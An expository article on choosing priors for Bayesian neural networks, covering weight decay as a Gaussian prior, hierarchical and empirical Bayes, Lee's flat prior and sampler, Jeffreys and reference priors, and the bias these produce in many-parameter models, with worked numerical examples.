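# Improper, hierarchical and empirical Bayes priors for neural networks

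## Priors on the weights of a neural network

Ordinary training of a neural network finds a single value for each of its adjustable numbers, called weights. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights. The distribution before seeing any data is the prior, which Bayes' rule combines with the data to give the posterior. Predictions are averaged over possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability. One benefit is a measure of uncertainty for every prediction. Neal (1992) argued in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* that searching for a single optimal weight vector can also lead to overfitting (fitting the noise in the training data, which increases error on new data), and that averaging over many networks avoids this without holding back any data for validation.

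Choosing a prior for a neural network's weights is difficult. A physicist may have an opinion about the mass of a particle before an experiment, but hardly anyone has one about the weight that joins the third input to the eleventh hidden unit. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) explains that, because of this difficulty, many applications use the simplest prior, an independent Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) adds that this default is not neutral, since the prior directly influences the posterior. The main alternatives were developed between 1991 and 2003.

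### The network and its likelihood

For a regression problem with $p$ inputs and one layer of $H$ hidden units, Lee, in *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* (2003), writes the model (in slightly different letters) as

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{H} \beta_j\,\Psi(\gamma_j' x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \Psi(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

for observations $i = 1, \dots, n$. Each input vector $x_i$ has a 1 in front, so that every hidden unit gets its own intercept. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $\gamma_j$, and passes it through the logistic function $\Psi$, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The output weights $\beta_j$ scale these curves and add them up. All the weights together form the vector $w$, which has $K = H(p+2)+1$ entries: 241 of them for a modest network of 10 inputs and 20 hidden units.

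With a single input, a hidden unit is a smooth step. Its centre lies at $-\gamma_{j0}/\gamma_{j1}$, its steepness grows with $\gamma_{j1}$, and $\beta_j$ sets its height. If the $\gamma$'s are fixed, the hidden units are regression variables and finding the $\beta$'s is ordinary linear regression. Much of the later argument about priors relies on this, because statisticians know a great deal about priors for linear regression but rather little about priors for the $\gamma$'s.

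For classification into $q$ classes, the network has one output per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_q(x)$, each with its own $\beta$'s, and the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities:

$$P(y = c \mid x, w) = \frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_{h=1}^{q} \exp f_h(x)}.$$

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data $D$ for a given setting of the weights. In the regression case, writing $f(x; w)$ for the noise-free output,

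$$p(D \mid w) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2} \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i; w)\big)^2\Big),$$

so the weights with the highest likelihood are the least-squares weights. This is where overfitting comes in. As Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, report from earlier work, once a network has more parameters than there are data points, even a simple two-layer one can represent any function on the sample. Least squares will then reproduce the noise perfectly.

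### Posterior and prediction

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior and rescales the result:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is the marginal likelihood, or evidence: the probability of the data after averaging over the weights under the prior. It does not depend on $w$, so anyone interested in a single model can ignore it. It matters for comparing models, or for comparing priors. For a new input $x_*$ the prediction is

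$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw,$$

which in practice means drawing, say, a thousand weight vectors from the posterior, running the network with each, and averaging the outputs. The average is over outputs and never over weights. Exchanging two hidden units leaves the function untouched but moves the weight vector somewhere else entirely, and the midpoint between two such vectors can be a useless network. Neal (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, notes that usually no single setting of the parameters reproduces the Bayesian prediction.

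### Weight decay is a Gaussian prior

Long before most practitioners thought about priors, they were already using one. Weight decay is a standard remedy for overfitting that adds a penalty on large weights to the training error. To see where the penalty comes from, give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the prior precision:

$$p(w \mid \alpha) = \Big(\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}\Big)^{K/2} \exp\Big(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2\Big).$$

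Minus the logarithm of this density is $\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum w_k^2$ plus a constant. Minus the logarithm of the posterior is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i; w)\big)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2 + \text{constant},$$

and the weights that minimise it, the posterior mode, are exactly the weights that penalised least squares would find. Multiplying through by $2\sigma^2$ shows that the mode depends only on the product $\alpha\sigma^2$, so noisier data call for a heavier penalty under the same prior. The name "decay" comes from gradient descent: the penalty contributes $\alpha w_k$ to the gradient, and each step of size $\eta$ multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\alpha$ before the data have any effect.

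A small example, which can be checked by hand, shows what $\alpha$ does. Suppose the observations at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ are $y = 0, 3, 1, 4$, the true function is the line $x - 0.5$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 1$. The network has three fixed hidden units, each steep enough to be practically a step from 0 to 1, at $x = 1.5$, $2.5$ and $3.5$. The output weights $\beta_1, \beta_2, \beta_3$ are then the jumps in the fitted function between neighbouring points. These weights have the Gaussian prior, and the intercept $\beta_0$ is unpenalised.

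| $\alpha$ | Fit at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ | Squared error on the data | Squared error against the true line | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 1, 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.24, 2.63, 1.37, 3.76 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.78, 1.96, 2.04, 2.22 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| $\infty$ | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

At $\alpha = 0$ the network passes through every point and reproduces all of the noise. As $\alpha$ grows without limit the fit becomes a flat line at the mean of the data. Both ends are equally bad as estimates of the true line, and the good fit lies between them. The last column is the effective number of parameters $g$, the number of directions in weight space that the data, and not the prior, determine. Of the three penalised weights here, the data settle the equivalent of about one when $\alpha = 1$. Lee (2003), in *Priors for Neural Networks*, describes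 the same two limits for weight decay in general: full shrinkage to a constant at the data mean, and no shrinkage at all, which is equivalent to a flat prior. (Shrinkage is the pull of a prior on the weights towards zero or some other centre.)

The value $\alpha = 1$ works well here because the true line climbs by 1 between neighbouring points, so a prior standard deviation of 1 for the jumps is the right size. In practice, nobody would know the size of the climb. Stopping at the posterior mode provides no way to set $\alpha$, which Lampinen and Vehtari (2001) call the method's main drawback in *Bayesian Approach for Neural Networks*. The user must guess $\alpha$ or find it by an external procedure such as cross-validation.

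Using one $\alpha$ for all the weights is also crude, because it ties together properties of the function that need not go together, such as wiggliness and a large vertical scale. Neal's (2012) lecture notes, *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, give each group of weights its own Gaussian and describe what each standard deviation controls in a wide network. The standard deviation of the input-to-hidden weights controls how wiggly the function is, and that of the hidden intercepts controls the range over which the wiggles occur. The standard deviation of the output weights controls the vertical scale, and it has to fall as $1/\sqrt{H}$ to keep that scale steady as hidden units are added.

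### The basic terms, on the mean of a Gaussian sample

The remaining terms all appear in a problem with one unknown, such as estimating a quantity $\mu$ from $n = 4$ measurements with known noise variance $\sigma^2 = 1$ and sample mean $\bar y = 2$.

A proper prior has a density that integrates to one. With $\mu \sim N(0, 1/\alpha)$ the posterior is Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\frac{n/\sigma^2}{n/\sigma^2 + \alpha}\,\bar y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n/\sigma^2 + \alpha}.$$

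For $\alpha = 1$ these come to 1.6 and 0.2, so the prior has pulled the estimate a fifth of the way to zero.

An improper prior has a density with an infinite integral, so it is not a probability distribution. The simplest is the flat prior, $p(\mu) \propto 1$ over the whole real line. Bayes' rule still gives a proper posterior here, $N(2, 0.25)$, centred on the sample mean. The usual defence of improper priors is that they do no harm so long as the posterior is proper. One observation is enough to guarantee a proper posterior for a Gaussian mean, but Lee warns that nothing guarantees one for a neural network.

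Flat priors are one kind of noninformative prior, which is a prior derived from a formal rule meant to express ignorance. A prior that is flat in one parameterisation is generally not flat in another. For example, a density constant in $\sigma^2$ is not constant in $\log \sigma^2$. The Jeffreys prior does not depend on the choice of parameterisation. It is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood responds to the parameters. For a Gaussian mean with known variance, the Jeffreys prior is flat. For a Gaussian variance with known mean, it is $1/\sigma^2$, which is flat in $\log \sigma^2$.

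The precision $\alpha$ in the proper prior is a hyperparameter, a parameter of the prior and not of the model for the data. A hierarchical prior puts a distribution, the hyperprior, on $\alpha$ as well, and averages over it. Suppose $\alpha$ is either 1 or 0.01, with equal probability. The sample mean has marginal distribution

$$\bar y \mid \alpha \sim N\big(0,\ \sigma^2/n + 1/\alpha\big),$$

whose density at $\bar y = 2$ is 0.072 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.039 for $\alpha = 0.01$. The data therefore shift the odds to about 65 to 35 in favour of $\alpha = 1$, and the estimate of $\mu$ is the weighted average of 1.6 and 1.995, or 1.74. Realistic hyperpriors are continuous. An inverse-gamma distribution on the variance $1/\alpha$, for instance, turns the Gaussian prior into a Student-t distribution once the variance is averaged out, with heavier tails that let an occasional large value through.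 Layering of this kind has a computational attraction too: as *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) observes, the prior on the weights is still Gaussian once the hyperparameters have values, so updating the weights remains a training problem with a quadratic penalty.

Empirical Bayes uses the single value of $\alpha$ that maximises the marginal likelihood and then treats it as known. In the example, the maximum falls where $\sigma^2/n + 1/\alpha = \bar y^2$, which gives $\alpha \approx 0.27$ and an estimate for $\mu$ of 1.875. This is questionable because it estimates the spread of a distribution from one draw and then ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. In a network, one $\alpha$ may govern hundreds of weights, so the data provide more information about it.

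The wide prior has a lower marginal likelihood than the narrow one, 0.039 against 0.072, even though it allows a posterior mean closer to the data, because it spreads its probability over values of $\mu$ far from anything observed. Neal illustrates this with a prior over lines that separate two classes of points. Of 10,000 lines drawn from the prior, 450 classified all seven data points correctly, giving a marginal likelihood of 0.045. Letting the lines lie up to 10 units from the origin, instead of 3, would have lowered this figure with the same data. He concludes that computing marginal likelihoods makes sense only after careful thought about the prior. For an improper prior, the marginal likelihood has no definite value, because the prior density is defined only up to an arbitrary constant.

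### Computing the posterior

None of the integrals above has a closed form for a neural network, so every method in this field uses an approximation. The Laplace approximation finds a mode $\hat w$ of the posterior, computes the matrix $A$ of second derivatives of the negative log posterior there, and replaces the posterior with the Gaussian $N(\hat w, A^{-1})$. This takes little more computation than ordinary training. According to Neal, it works well when there is a lot of data compared to the complexity of the model. But it describes only one of the many modes of a network's posterior.

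Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. It samples by a random walk that visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest version, each step proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts it with probability $\min(1, r)$, where $r$ is the posterior density at the new point divided by the density at the old one. The unknown $p(D)$ cancels in this ratio. Given enough steps, the samples come from the exact posterior, but this can take a very large number of steps, and no test can prove that a chain has run long enough.

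### What a prior restrains and what it leaves behind

For the same four data points with $\alpha = 10$, the posterior mean at $x = 4$ is 2.22 and the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.3. The true value is 3.5 and the observation was 4. The interval is narrow and excludes the true value because the prior is narrow. This is a prior artefact, a feature of the fitted function or its uncertainty that comes from an arbitrary choice of prior rather than from data or real belief. With $\alpha = 0$, the wider interval of 4 ± 2 includes the true value, but the fitted function follows the noise in the data.

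An informative prior restrains overfitting more than a vague one, but it can also influence the results more. This trade-off is central to the choice of prior, and people on both sides recognize it. Lee, who argues for a flat prior, grants that shrinkage helps guard against overfitting and that a noninformative prior needs more care. Neal, who works with elaborate proper priors, asks for a prior that gives no real possibility a tiny probability but does not spread over every possibility, however unrealistic. It is hard to tell whether a given prior meets both requirements in a space of 241 dimensions.

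Leaving out the prior does not avoid the problem either. Fixing the number of hidden units at three assigns zero probability to every function that needs four. Lampinen and Vehtari similarly object that assuming Gaussian noise amounts to using an infinite amount of prior information. They think practical models more often have priors that are too strict than too little prior knowledge.

It is less clear how much the choice of prior matters in large modern networks. Cheng and colleagues trained image classifiers on three standard datasets under Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors. They found that the family of prior made little difference, much less than the method of approximating the posterior. However, they held each prior's hyperparameters fixed, so the result is more relevant to a prior's shape than to its scale, and changing the scale is what took the fit from a zigzag to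 a flat line in the table.

### Three responses

The Bayesian reading of weight decay goes back to *Bayesian Back-Propagation* (1991), in which Buntine and Weigend interpreted the penalty term as a form of prior probability and integrated out the weight-decay parameter. Later authors took different approaches to this parameter and the associated prior.

*A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) brought empirical Bayes to neural networks. It sets the hyperparameters to the values that maximise a Laplace approximation to the evidence. Lampinen and Vehtari call this the first practical Bayesian method for neural networks.

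The hierarchical approach treats the hyperparameters as uncertain and averages over them by MCMC. Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996) gave this approach its best-known form, in which each group of weights has its own scale. Müller and Rios Insua's *Issues in Bayesian Analysis of Neural Network Models* (1998) followed with an efficient sampling scheme and a simpler, three-level prior.

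In 2003, Lee proposed dropping the hierarchy and using an improper prior that is flat in every weight and in $\log \sigma^2$, with some restrictions on the weights to keep the posterior proper.

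## The case for flat and other noninformative priors

Lee argues for a flat prior on the grounds that a prior should record earlier data, somebody's beliefs, or both, and nobody can record a belief about a parameter without knowing what the parameter does. Lee thinks few people realise how hard this is for a neural network. A single hidden unit is easy to interpret, but overlapping units combine into curves that are not apparent from their separate weights, as he shows with a two-unit fit to data from motorcycle crashes. Anyone who gives such a weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1 is asserting that it lies between −2 and 2 with 95% probability, and Lee advises against asserting this without grounds.

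The usual solution is to put a prior on the variance too. Lee objects that the user must still choose constants, now those of the hyperprior, with little guidance on how they affect the posterior. Shrinkage can also rule out a small network that fits well but has large weights, so the user needs more hidden units to fit the same curve.

### The prior and what it offers

Lee's prior is

$$\pi(\beta, \gamma, \sigma^2) \propto \frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

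Neither $\beta$ nor $\gamma$ appears on the right, so the density is constant in every weight over the whole real line. The noise variance must be positive, so the prior is flat in its logarithm instead. If $u = \log \sigma^2$, then $d\sigma^2 = \sigma^2\,du$, and the density of $u$ is $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\sigma^2 = 1$. A noise variance between 0.1 and 1 therefore has the same prior mass as one between 1 and 10.

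Statisticians have long used this prior for linear regression, and Lee applies it to neural networks because a network with fixed hidden units is a linear regression. This reasoning covers $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$ but not the hidden-layer weights. In *Priors for Neural Networks*, Lee calls the prior for those weights "a more tender question" and offers a flat prior only as one obvious approach.

There are no hyperparameters to choose. The most probable weights are also the least-squares weights. To see this, let $S(w)$ be the sum of squared errors on the training data and integrate $\sigma^2$ out of the posterior:

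$$p(w \mid D) \propto \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,(\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\,e^{-S(w)/2\sigma^2}\,d\sigma^2 \propto S(w)^{-n/2},$$

which is largest where $S(w)$ is smallest. A Bayesian can therefore compare results directly with those of somebody who trained the same network in the ordinary way, and still has error bars and the option of averaging over several networks.

The prior also does not depend on the units of measurement. If an input changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the slope weight must become $\gamma_1/1.8$ and the intercept $\gamma_0 - 32\gamma_1/1.8$ to keep the function the same. This change of variables is linear with a constant Jacobian (the factor by which it stretches volume), so a flat density stays flat. Rescaling the output multiplies $\beta$ and $\sigma$ by a constant, which also leaves $d\sigma^2/\sigma^2$ unchanged. A fixed Gaussian prior does depend on units, since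 $N(0,1)$ on a slope per degree Celsius and $N(0,1)$ on a slope per degree Fahrenheit are different priors and give different fits. Most users avoid this by standardising their variables first, which makes the result depend on a seemingly harmless convention.

Lee also cites a consistency theorem. As $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates around the true distribution of the data in Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. He grants that many other network priors have this property too, so the theorem is reassuring about the flat prior but is not a reason to prefer it.

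### A simple sampler

Lee's last argument is computational. With the hidden-layer weights $\gamma$ fixed, the other parameters have standard distributions that can be sampled exactly, so only the $\gamma$'s need a random walk. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row per observation, holding a 1 and then the outputs of the $H$ hidden units. To keep the posterior proper, Lee restricts the prior to weights for which the determinant of $Z'Z$ exceeds 0.0001 and every hidden-layer weight is below 100,000 in absolute value. The determinant approaches zero when two hidden units give nearly the same outputs on the data, or when one unit's output is nearly constant across the data. The algorithm is as follows.

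1. Start from arbitrary $\gamma$'s and compute $Z$.
2. Regress $y$ on $Z$ by least squares, giving coefficients $\hat\beta$ and a residual sum of squares $R$. Draw $\sigma^2$ from an inverse-gamma distribution with shape $(n-H-1)/2$ and scale $R/2$.
3. Draw $\beta$ from the normal distribution $N\big(\hat\beta,\ \sigma^2 (Z'Z)^{-1}\big)$.
4. For each hidden unit $j$ in turn, propose new weights $\tilde\gamma_j$ by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to the current ones, and recompute $Z$. If the proposal breaks either bound, reject it. Otherwise accept it with probability $\min(1, r)$, with $r$ the posterior ratio defined earlier.
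5. Return to step 2, and repeat for as many iterations as needed.

The prior cancels from the ratio in step 4, which leaves $r = \exp\{-(S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}})/2\sigma^2\}$. The sampler always accepts a proposal that fits the data better and sometimes accepts one that fits worse, more often when the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is large.

The four data points used earlier ($y = 0, 3, 1, 4$ at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$) illustrate the middle steps. Suppose there is a single hidden unit that is practically a step at $x = 2.5$. Least squares gives $\hat\beta_0 = 1.5$ and $\hat\beta_1 = 1$, with $R = 9$. Step 2 draws $\sigma^2$ from an inverse-gamma with shape 1 and scale 4.5, and step 3 draws $\beta_1$ from $N(1, \sigma^2)$. The determinant of $Z'Z$ is 4, well inside the bound. If the step moved to the left of $x = 1$, the unit would output 1 at every data point, the determinant would be zero,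 and the sampler would reject the move. The sampler also needs more observations than output weights. With three hidden units, the shape parameter in step 2 would be zero, and no such inverse-gamma distribution exists.

Lee regards the values 0.0001 and 100,000 as arbitrary, and says that they rarely affect the fit because the logistic function is numerically equal to 1 once its argument passes 40. He also bounds the $\beta$'s for numerical stability. The step size of 0.05 is meant to be tuned until the sampler accepts about 40% of proposals. More elaborate samplers also work with this prior, but Lee prefers to write a short program and run it for longer. On a dataset of abalone ages, his 30,000 iterations took twelve minutes, while 1,000 iterations of Neal's software took six hours, although Neal's network had sixteen hidden units and Lee's had two.

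### Flat in which parameters?

The invariance above holds only for linear changes of parameters, which Lee names as the main drawback of flat priors. For example, a one-input hidden unit can also be described by its centre $c = -\gamma_0/\gamma_1$ and steepness $s = \gamma_1$. Changing from $(\gamma_0, \gamma_1)$ to $(c, s)$ multiplies the density by the Jacobian $|s|$, so a prior that is flat in the weights is proportional to $|s|$. It puts three times as much prior mass on steepness between 10 and 20 as on steepness between 0 and 10. An equally ignorant analyst could instead start with a flat prior on centre and steepness, which is proportional to $1/|\gamma_1|$ in terms of the weights.

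This weakens Lee's argument from ignorance. Someone who cannot interpret $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ has no more reason to put a flat prior on them than on any other pair of numbers describing the same unit, and the choice affects the fitted function. *Predictive Complexity Priors* (Nalisnick, Gordon and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) makes a similar but more general complaint that priors that look benign and uninformative on a network's parameters can have unintuitive and harmful effects on its predictions. It instead defines the prior by comparing the network's predictions with those of a reference model.

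### The Jeffreys prior for a network

The Jeffreys prior was designed to remove exactly this dependence on parameterisation, and in *Priors for Neural Networks* Lee works it out for the one-layer regression network. It requires the Fisher information, which for Gaussian noise has a simple form. An observation is informative about a weight to the extent that a change in the weight moves the network's output by more than the noise. Let $J$ be the matrix whose row $i$ holds the derivatives of $f(x_i; w)$ with respect to each of the $K$ weights. For an output weight $\beta_j$ the derivative is $z_{ij}$, the output of hidden unit $j$ (or 1 for the intercept). For a hidden-layer weight $\gamma_{jh}$ the chain rule gives

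$$\frac{\partial f(x_i; w)}{\partial \gamma_{jh}} = \beta_j\, x_{ih}\, z_{ij}(1 - z_{ij}).$$

In terms of the noise precision $\tau = 1/\sigma^2$, the information matrix is

$$I(w, \tau) = \begin{pmatrix} \tau J'J & 0 \\ 0 & n/2\tau^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the square root of its determinant is the prior,

$$P_J \propto \tau^{(K-2)/2}\,|J'J|^{1/2}.$$

The power of $\tau$ arises because each weight contributes one factor of $\tau$ to the determinant. For the network with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, the power is 119.5, so the prior density rises very steeply as the noise variance falls. Lee finds this odd and points out an analogous problem in linear regression, where the joint rule gives the posterior for $\sigma^2$ the full $n$ degrees of freedom, with no reduction for the number of coefficients estimated. In the four-point example, the noise variance estimate would be $9/4$ instead of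 $9/2$.

Jeffreys himself often preferred to treat different classes of parameter separately, and Lee follows him. The independence Jeffreys prior applies the rule to $\gamma$, to $\beta$ and to $\tau$ in turn, holding the other two fixed, and multiplies the results. For $\beta$ the information does not depend on $\beta$, so its part is flat. For $\tau$ the rule gives $1/\tau$. For $\gamma$ the factors $\beta_j$ count as constants and drop out. What remains is

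$$P_{IJ} \propto \frac{1}{\tau}\,|F'F|^{1/2}, \qquad F_{i,(jh)} = x_{ih}\, z_{ij}(1 - z_{ij}).$$

Since $d\tau/\tau$ and $d\sigma^2/\sigma^2$ are the same up to sign, this is Lee's flat prior multiplied by $|F'F|^{1/2}$. The extra factor is small when a unit is saturated at nearly all the data points, because $z(1-z)$ is then close to zero, and it vanishes when two units coincide. It also corrects the flat prior's tilt towards steep units. With one unit, one input, and data points spread evenly and densely on both sides of the step, the factor is proportional to $1/s^2$. After the change to centre and steepness, the prior is $|s|/s^2 = 1/|s|$, which is flat in the centre and in the logarithm of the steepness, just as the prior on $\sigma^2$ is flat in $\log \sigma^2$.

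With this correction, the sampler must compute the determinant of a matrix with $H(p+1)$ rows, 220 for the network above, for every proposed move. The matrix $F$ has one row per observation, so with fewer than 220 observations $F'F$ is singular and the formula gives zero for every setting of the weights. The prior also depends on the observed inputs. According to Lee, both Jeffreys priors, like the flat prior, still give an improper posterior unless the user truncates the range of the weights.

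*Jeffreys' prior for layered neural networks* also finds the Jeffreys prior awkward, because it is hard to write as a simple function of the parameters, and uses numerical analysis and an approximation instead. Lee (2005), in *Default Priors for Neural Network Classification*, considers flat, Jeffreys and reference priors for classifiers. In classification, the Jeffreys prior is no longer flat in the output weights. With two classes, each observation contributes information in proportion to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of one class, so the prior density is low for output weights that make every prediction nearly certain.

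### Flat on the output weights only

A compromise keeps the flat prior where the regression analogy supports it and gives up on it elsewhere. Lee's hybrid prior is

$$P(\beta) \propto 1, \qquad P(\sigma^2) \propto \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \gamma_{jh} \sim N(0, \nu) \text{ independently.}$$

This is weight decay applied to the hidden layer alone. The Gaussian prevents the hidden units from becoming arbitrarily steep, and Lee states that the posterior is proper without further bounds. The output weights can still take whatever size fits the data. Changing the output's unit of measurement still makes no difference, since that affects only $\beta$ and $\sigma$, but changing an input's unit now does.

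It also reintroduces a hyperparameter, $\nu$, for which Lee says practitioners have various rules of thumb. Robinson, in *Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, starts from the same observation as Lee, that network parameters are "notoriously hard to interpret", but concludes that priors should encourage parsimony. According to Lee, Robinson puts an inverse-gamma hyperprior on $\nu$, which gives each unit's weights a multivariate t distribution, and then adds penalties that push the fit towards additive or non-overlapping units. The resulting prior is noninformative about little besides $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$.

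### Reference priors

Another formal rule, which Bernardo proposed in 1979, asks which prior would let the data have the most influence. Nalisnick and Smyth (2017), in *Learning Approximately Objective Priors*, define a reference prior as the one that maximises the mutual information between parameters and data,

$$I(w; D) = \int p(D)\; \mathrm{KL}\big[p(w \mid D)\,\|\,p(w)\big]\, dD.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, so the integral is how far the data will move the prior on average. Like the Jeffreys prior, the reference prior does not depend on the parameterisation, and the two coincide for a single parameter and unlimited data. *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence* (Van Biesbroeck, 2023) extends the link to a wider family of divergences and proves that, without constraints,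 the Jeffreys prior maximises the generalised mutual information. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the Jeffreys prior that does not rely on invariance alone.

With limited data, the reference prior looks very different from its large-sample limit. *Deep Reference Priors* (Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari, 2022) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. A single toss can yield at most one bit of information, and the prior that achieves this maximum puts half its probability on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails. With 10 or 50 tosses, the prior has more of these isolated points, or atoms, and they lie closer together. As the number of tosses goes to infinity, they merge into the Jeffreys prior.

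Nobody can derive a reference prior for a neural network by hand, because the calculation needs a formula for the posterior. In *On Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes the 2017 work, Nalisnick (2018) credits Lee with a Jeffreys prior for the output weights and considers earlier layers intractable, but Lee's formula also covers the hidden layer. With Gaussian noise, $|J'J|^{1/2}$ is the right expression for a network of any depth, but $J'J$ is then enormous and usually singular.

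Nalisnick and Smyth therefore approximate. They choose a family of distributions that is easy to sample from, such as the outputs of a small network fed with random noise, and adjust it by gradient ascent on a lower bound for the mutual information:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{D \mid w}\Big[\log p(D \mid w) - \max_s \log p(D \mid w_s)\Big],$$

where the $w_s$ are other draws from the same prior. The bound is high when each parameter setting generates datasets that the other settings would be unlikely to produce. For a Gaussian mean, maximising it widens the prior without limit, which is the flat prior again. The method also recovered the known Jeffreys priors for a coin's bias, a Gaussian standard deviation and a Poisson rate.

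The only neural network they tested was a variational autoencoder, a model that generates images from a few hidden variables. They learned a prior for two of those variables, not for the weights. It had several modes and a variance of roughly 200, whereas the usual choice is a standard Gaussian. Although they set out to make reference priors practical, they were not optimistic about using them for weights. They write that a reference prior will likely make predictions worse when a model needs regularisation, and that problems with over 100 dimensions are badly suited to reference priors anyway, because of overfitting. These objections apply to nearly every network in use.

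Gao and colleagues put a discrete reference prior on the weights of deep networks. Its atoms are a finite set of complete networks with equal probability, and gradient ascent on the mutual information makes each network's predictions confident but different from the others'. They demonstrated this with 3,000 small networks trained to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. They rejected Nalisnick and Smyth's continuous families because, in their view, smoothing the atoms defeats the purpose of finding a diverse set of models. Since a prior may depend on the inputs but not on the labels, they could use unlabelled images to construct it. With five labelled examples per class, they reached 85.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image benchmark, which was competitive with the best semi-supervised methods of the time. However, they tuned both the number of atoms and the balance between confidence and disagreement,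 so the method is far from Lee's idea of a prior that leaves the user nothing to decide.

More recent work has improved the approximation but does not apply it to network weights. *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks* (Baillie, Van Biesbroeck and Gauchy, 2025) trains a network to generate an approximate reference prior for another statistical model. The method can impose constraints that make the prior proper, and it samples the posterior by MCMC even when the prior's density has no known formula.

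### Bias when parameters outnumber what the data can determine

Lee cites Kass and Wasserman's 1996 review, *The selection of prior distributions by formal rules*, as a guide to the tradition he is joining, but their conclusion is less encouraging than the citation suggests. They judge Jeffreys's rules reasonable when there is plenty of data, but consider it dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters.

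Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, trace the danger to the effect on the Jeffreys prior of parameter directions that the data do not determine. Fisher information defines a distance between parameter settings, measured in standard deviations of the data, and two settings less than about 1 apart are practically indistinguishable. Scientific models with many parameters typically have a few long directions, which the data determine, and many directions shorter than 1, which they do not. The Jeffreys prior assigns weight in proportion to volume, as measured by this distance. Its weight at each point along a long direction is therefore multiplied by the model's thickness there in every short direction, although no experiment could detect that thickness. If 25 short directions are each twice as thick at one end of the model as at the other, the prior puts $2^{25}$, or about 34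 million, times as much density at the thick end.

Their simplest example is a cone with one long direction $\theta_1$ and $d-1$ short ones that taper to a point. The Jeffreys prior along the long direction is proportional to $\theta_1^{d-1}$, and for an observation $x$ the posterior mean is off by about $(d-1)/x$ standard deviations, which is more than two when $d = 26$ and $x = 10$. They also tested a more realistic model, a sum of exponential decays with unknown rates, observed at 26 time points with a fixed amount of noise. With three decay rates, the Jeffreys posterior fitted the data reasonably well. With 26 rates and the same data, it lay more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit, and the experiment provided less than one bit of information about the parameters. The additional parameters hardly change the predictions, so this failure is distinct from overfitting.

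More data would solve the problem only in principle. Repeating an experiment $M$ times lengthens every direction by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, so a direction $10^{-10}$ times as long as the leading one needs $10^{20}$ repetitions to reach the length the leading one has after a single experiment. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) estimates that one toy model would need more repetitions than there are seconds in the age of the universe. The Jeffreys prior does not account for this because it depends on the type of experiment and not on the quantity of data, as *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) notes.

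Flat priors can also bias estimates. *An analysis of parameter compression and full-modeling techniques with Velocileptors* (2024) describes biases from both flat and Jeffreys priors that cosmologists encountered while preparing to analyse galaxy surveys. When the data only weakly constrain the clustering strength of matter, flat priors on the model's nuisance parameters pull the estimate down, because there is more volume at large values of those parameters. A Jeffreys prior pulls the same estimate up. The flat prior on a hidden unit's weights works similarly. Most of its volume belongs to very steep units, and once a unit's transition is narrower than the spacing between data points, making it steeper has no observable effect.

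Abbott and Machta propose using the reference prior for the amount of data actually available, atoms included. In the decay model, its performance did not decline as they added parameters beyond the third. But it is very hard to compute, and they suggest that users may have to settle for an adjustable family of priors that approximates it. They also tested an ordinary proper prior, log-normal in each decay rate. It did better than Jeffreys in high dimensions but still got worse as the number of parameters grew, so a proper prior does not necessarily prevent this bias. They did not test a neural network, though they list networks among the models for which nobody knows which details are safe to ignore.

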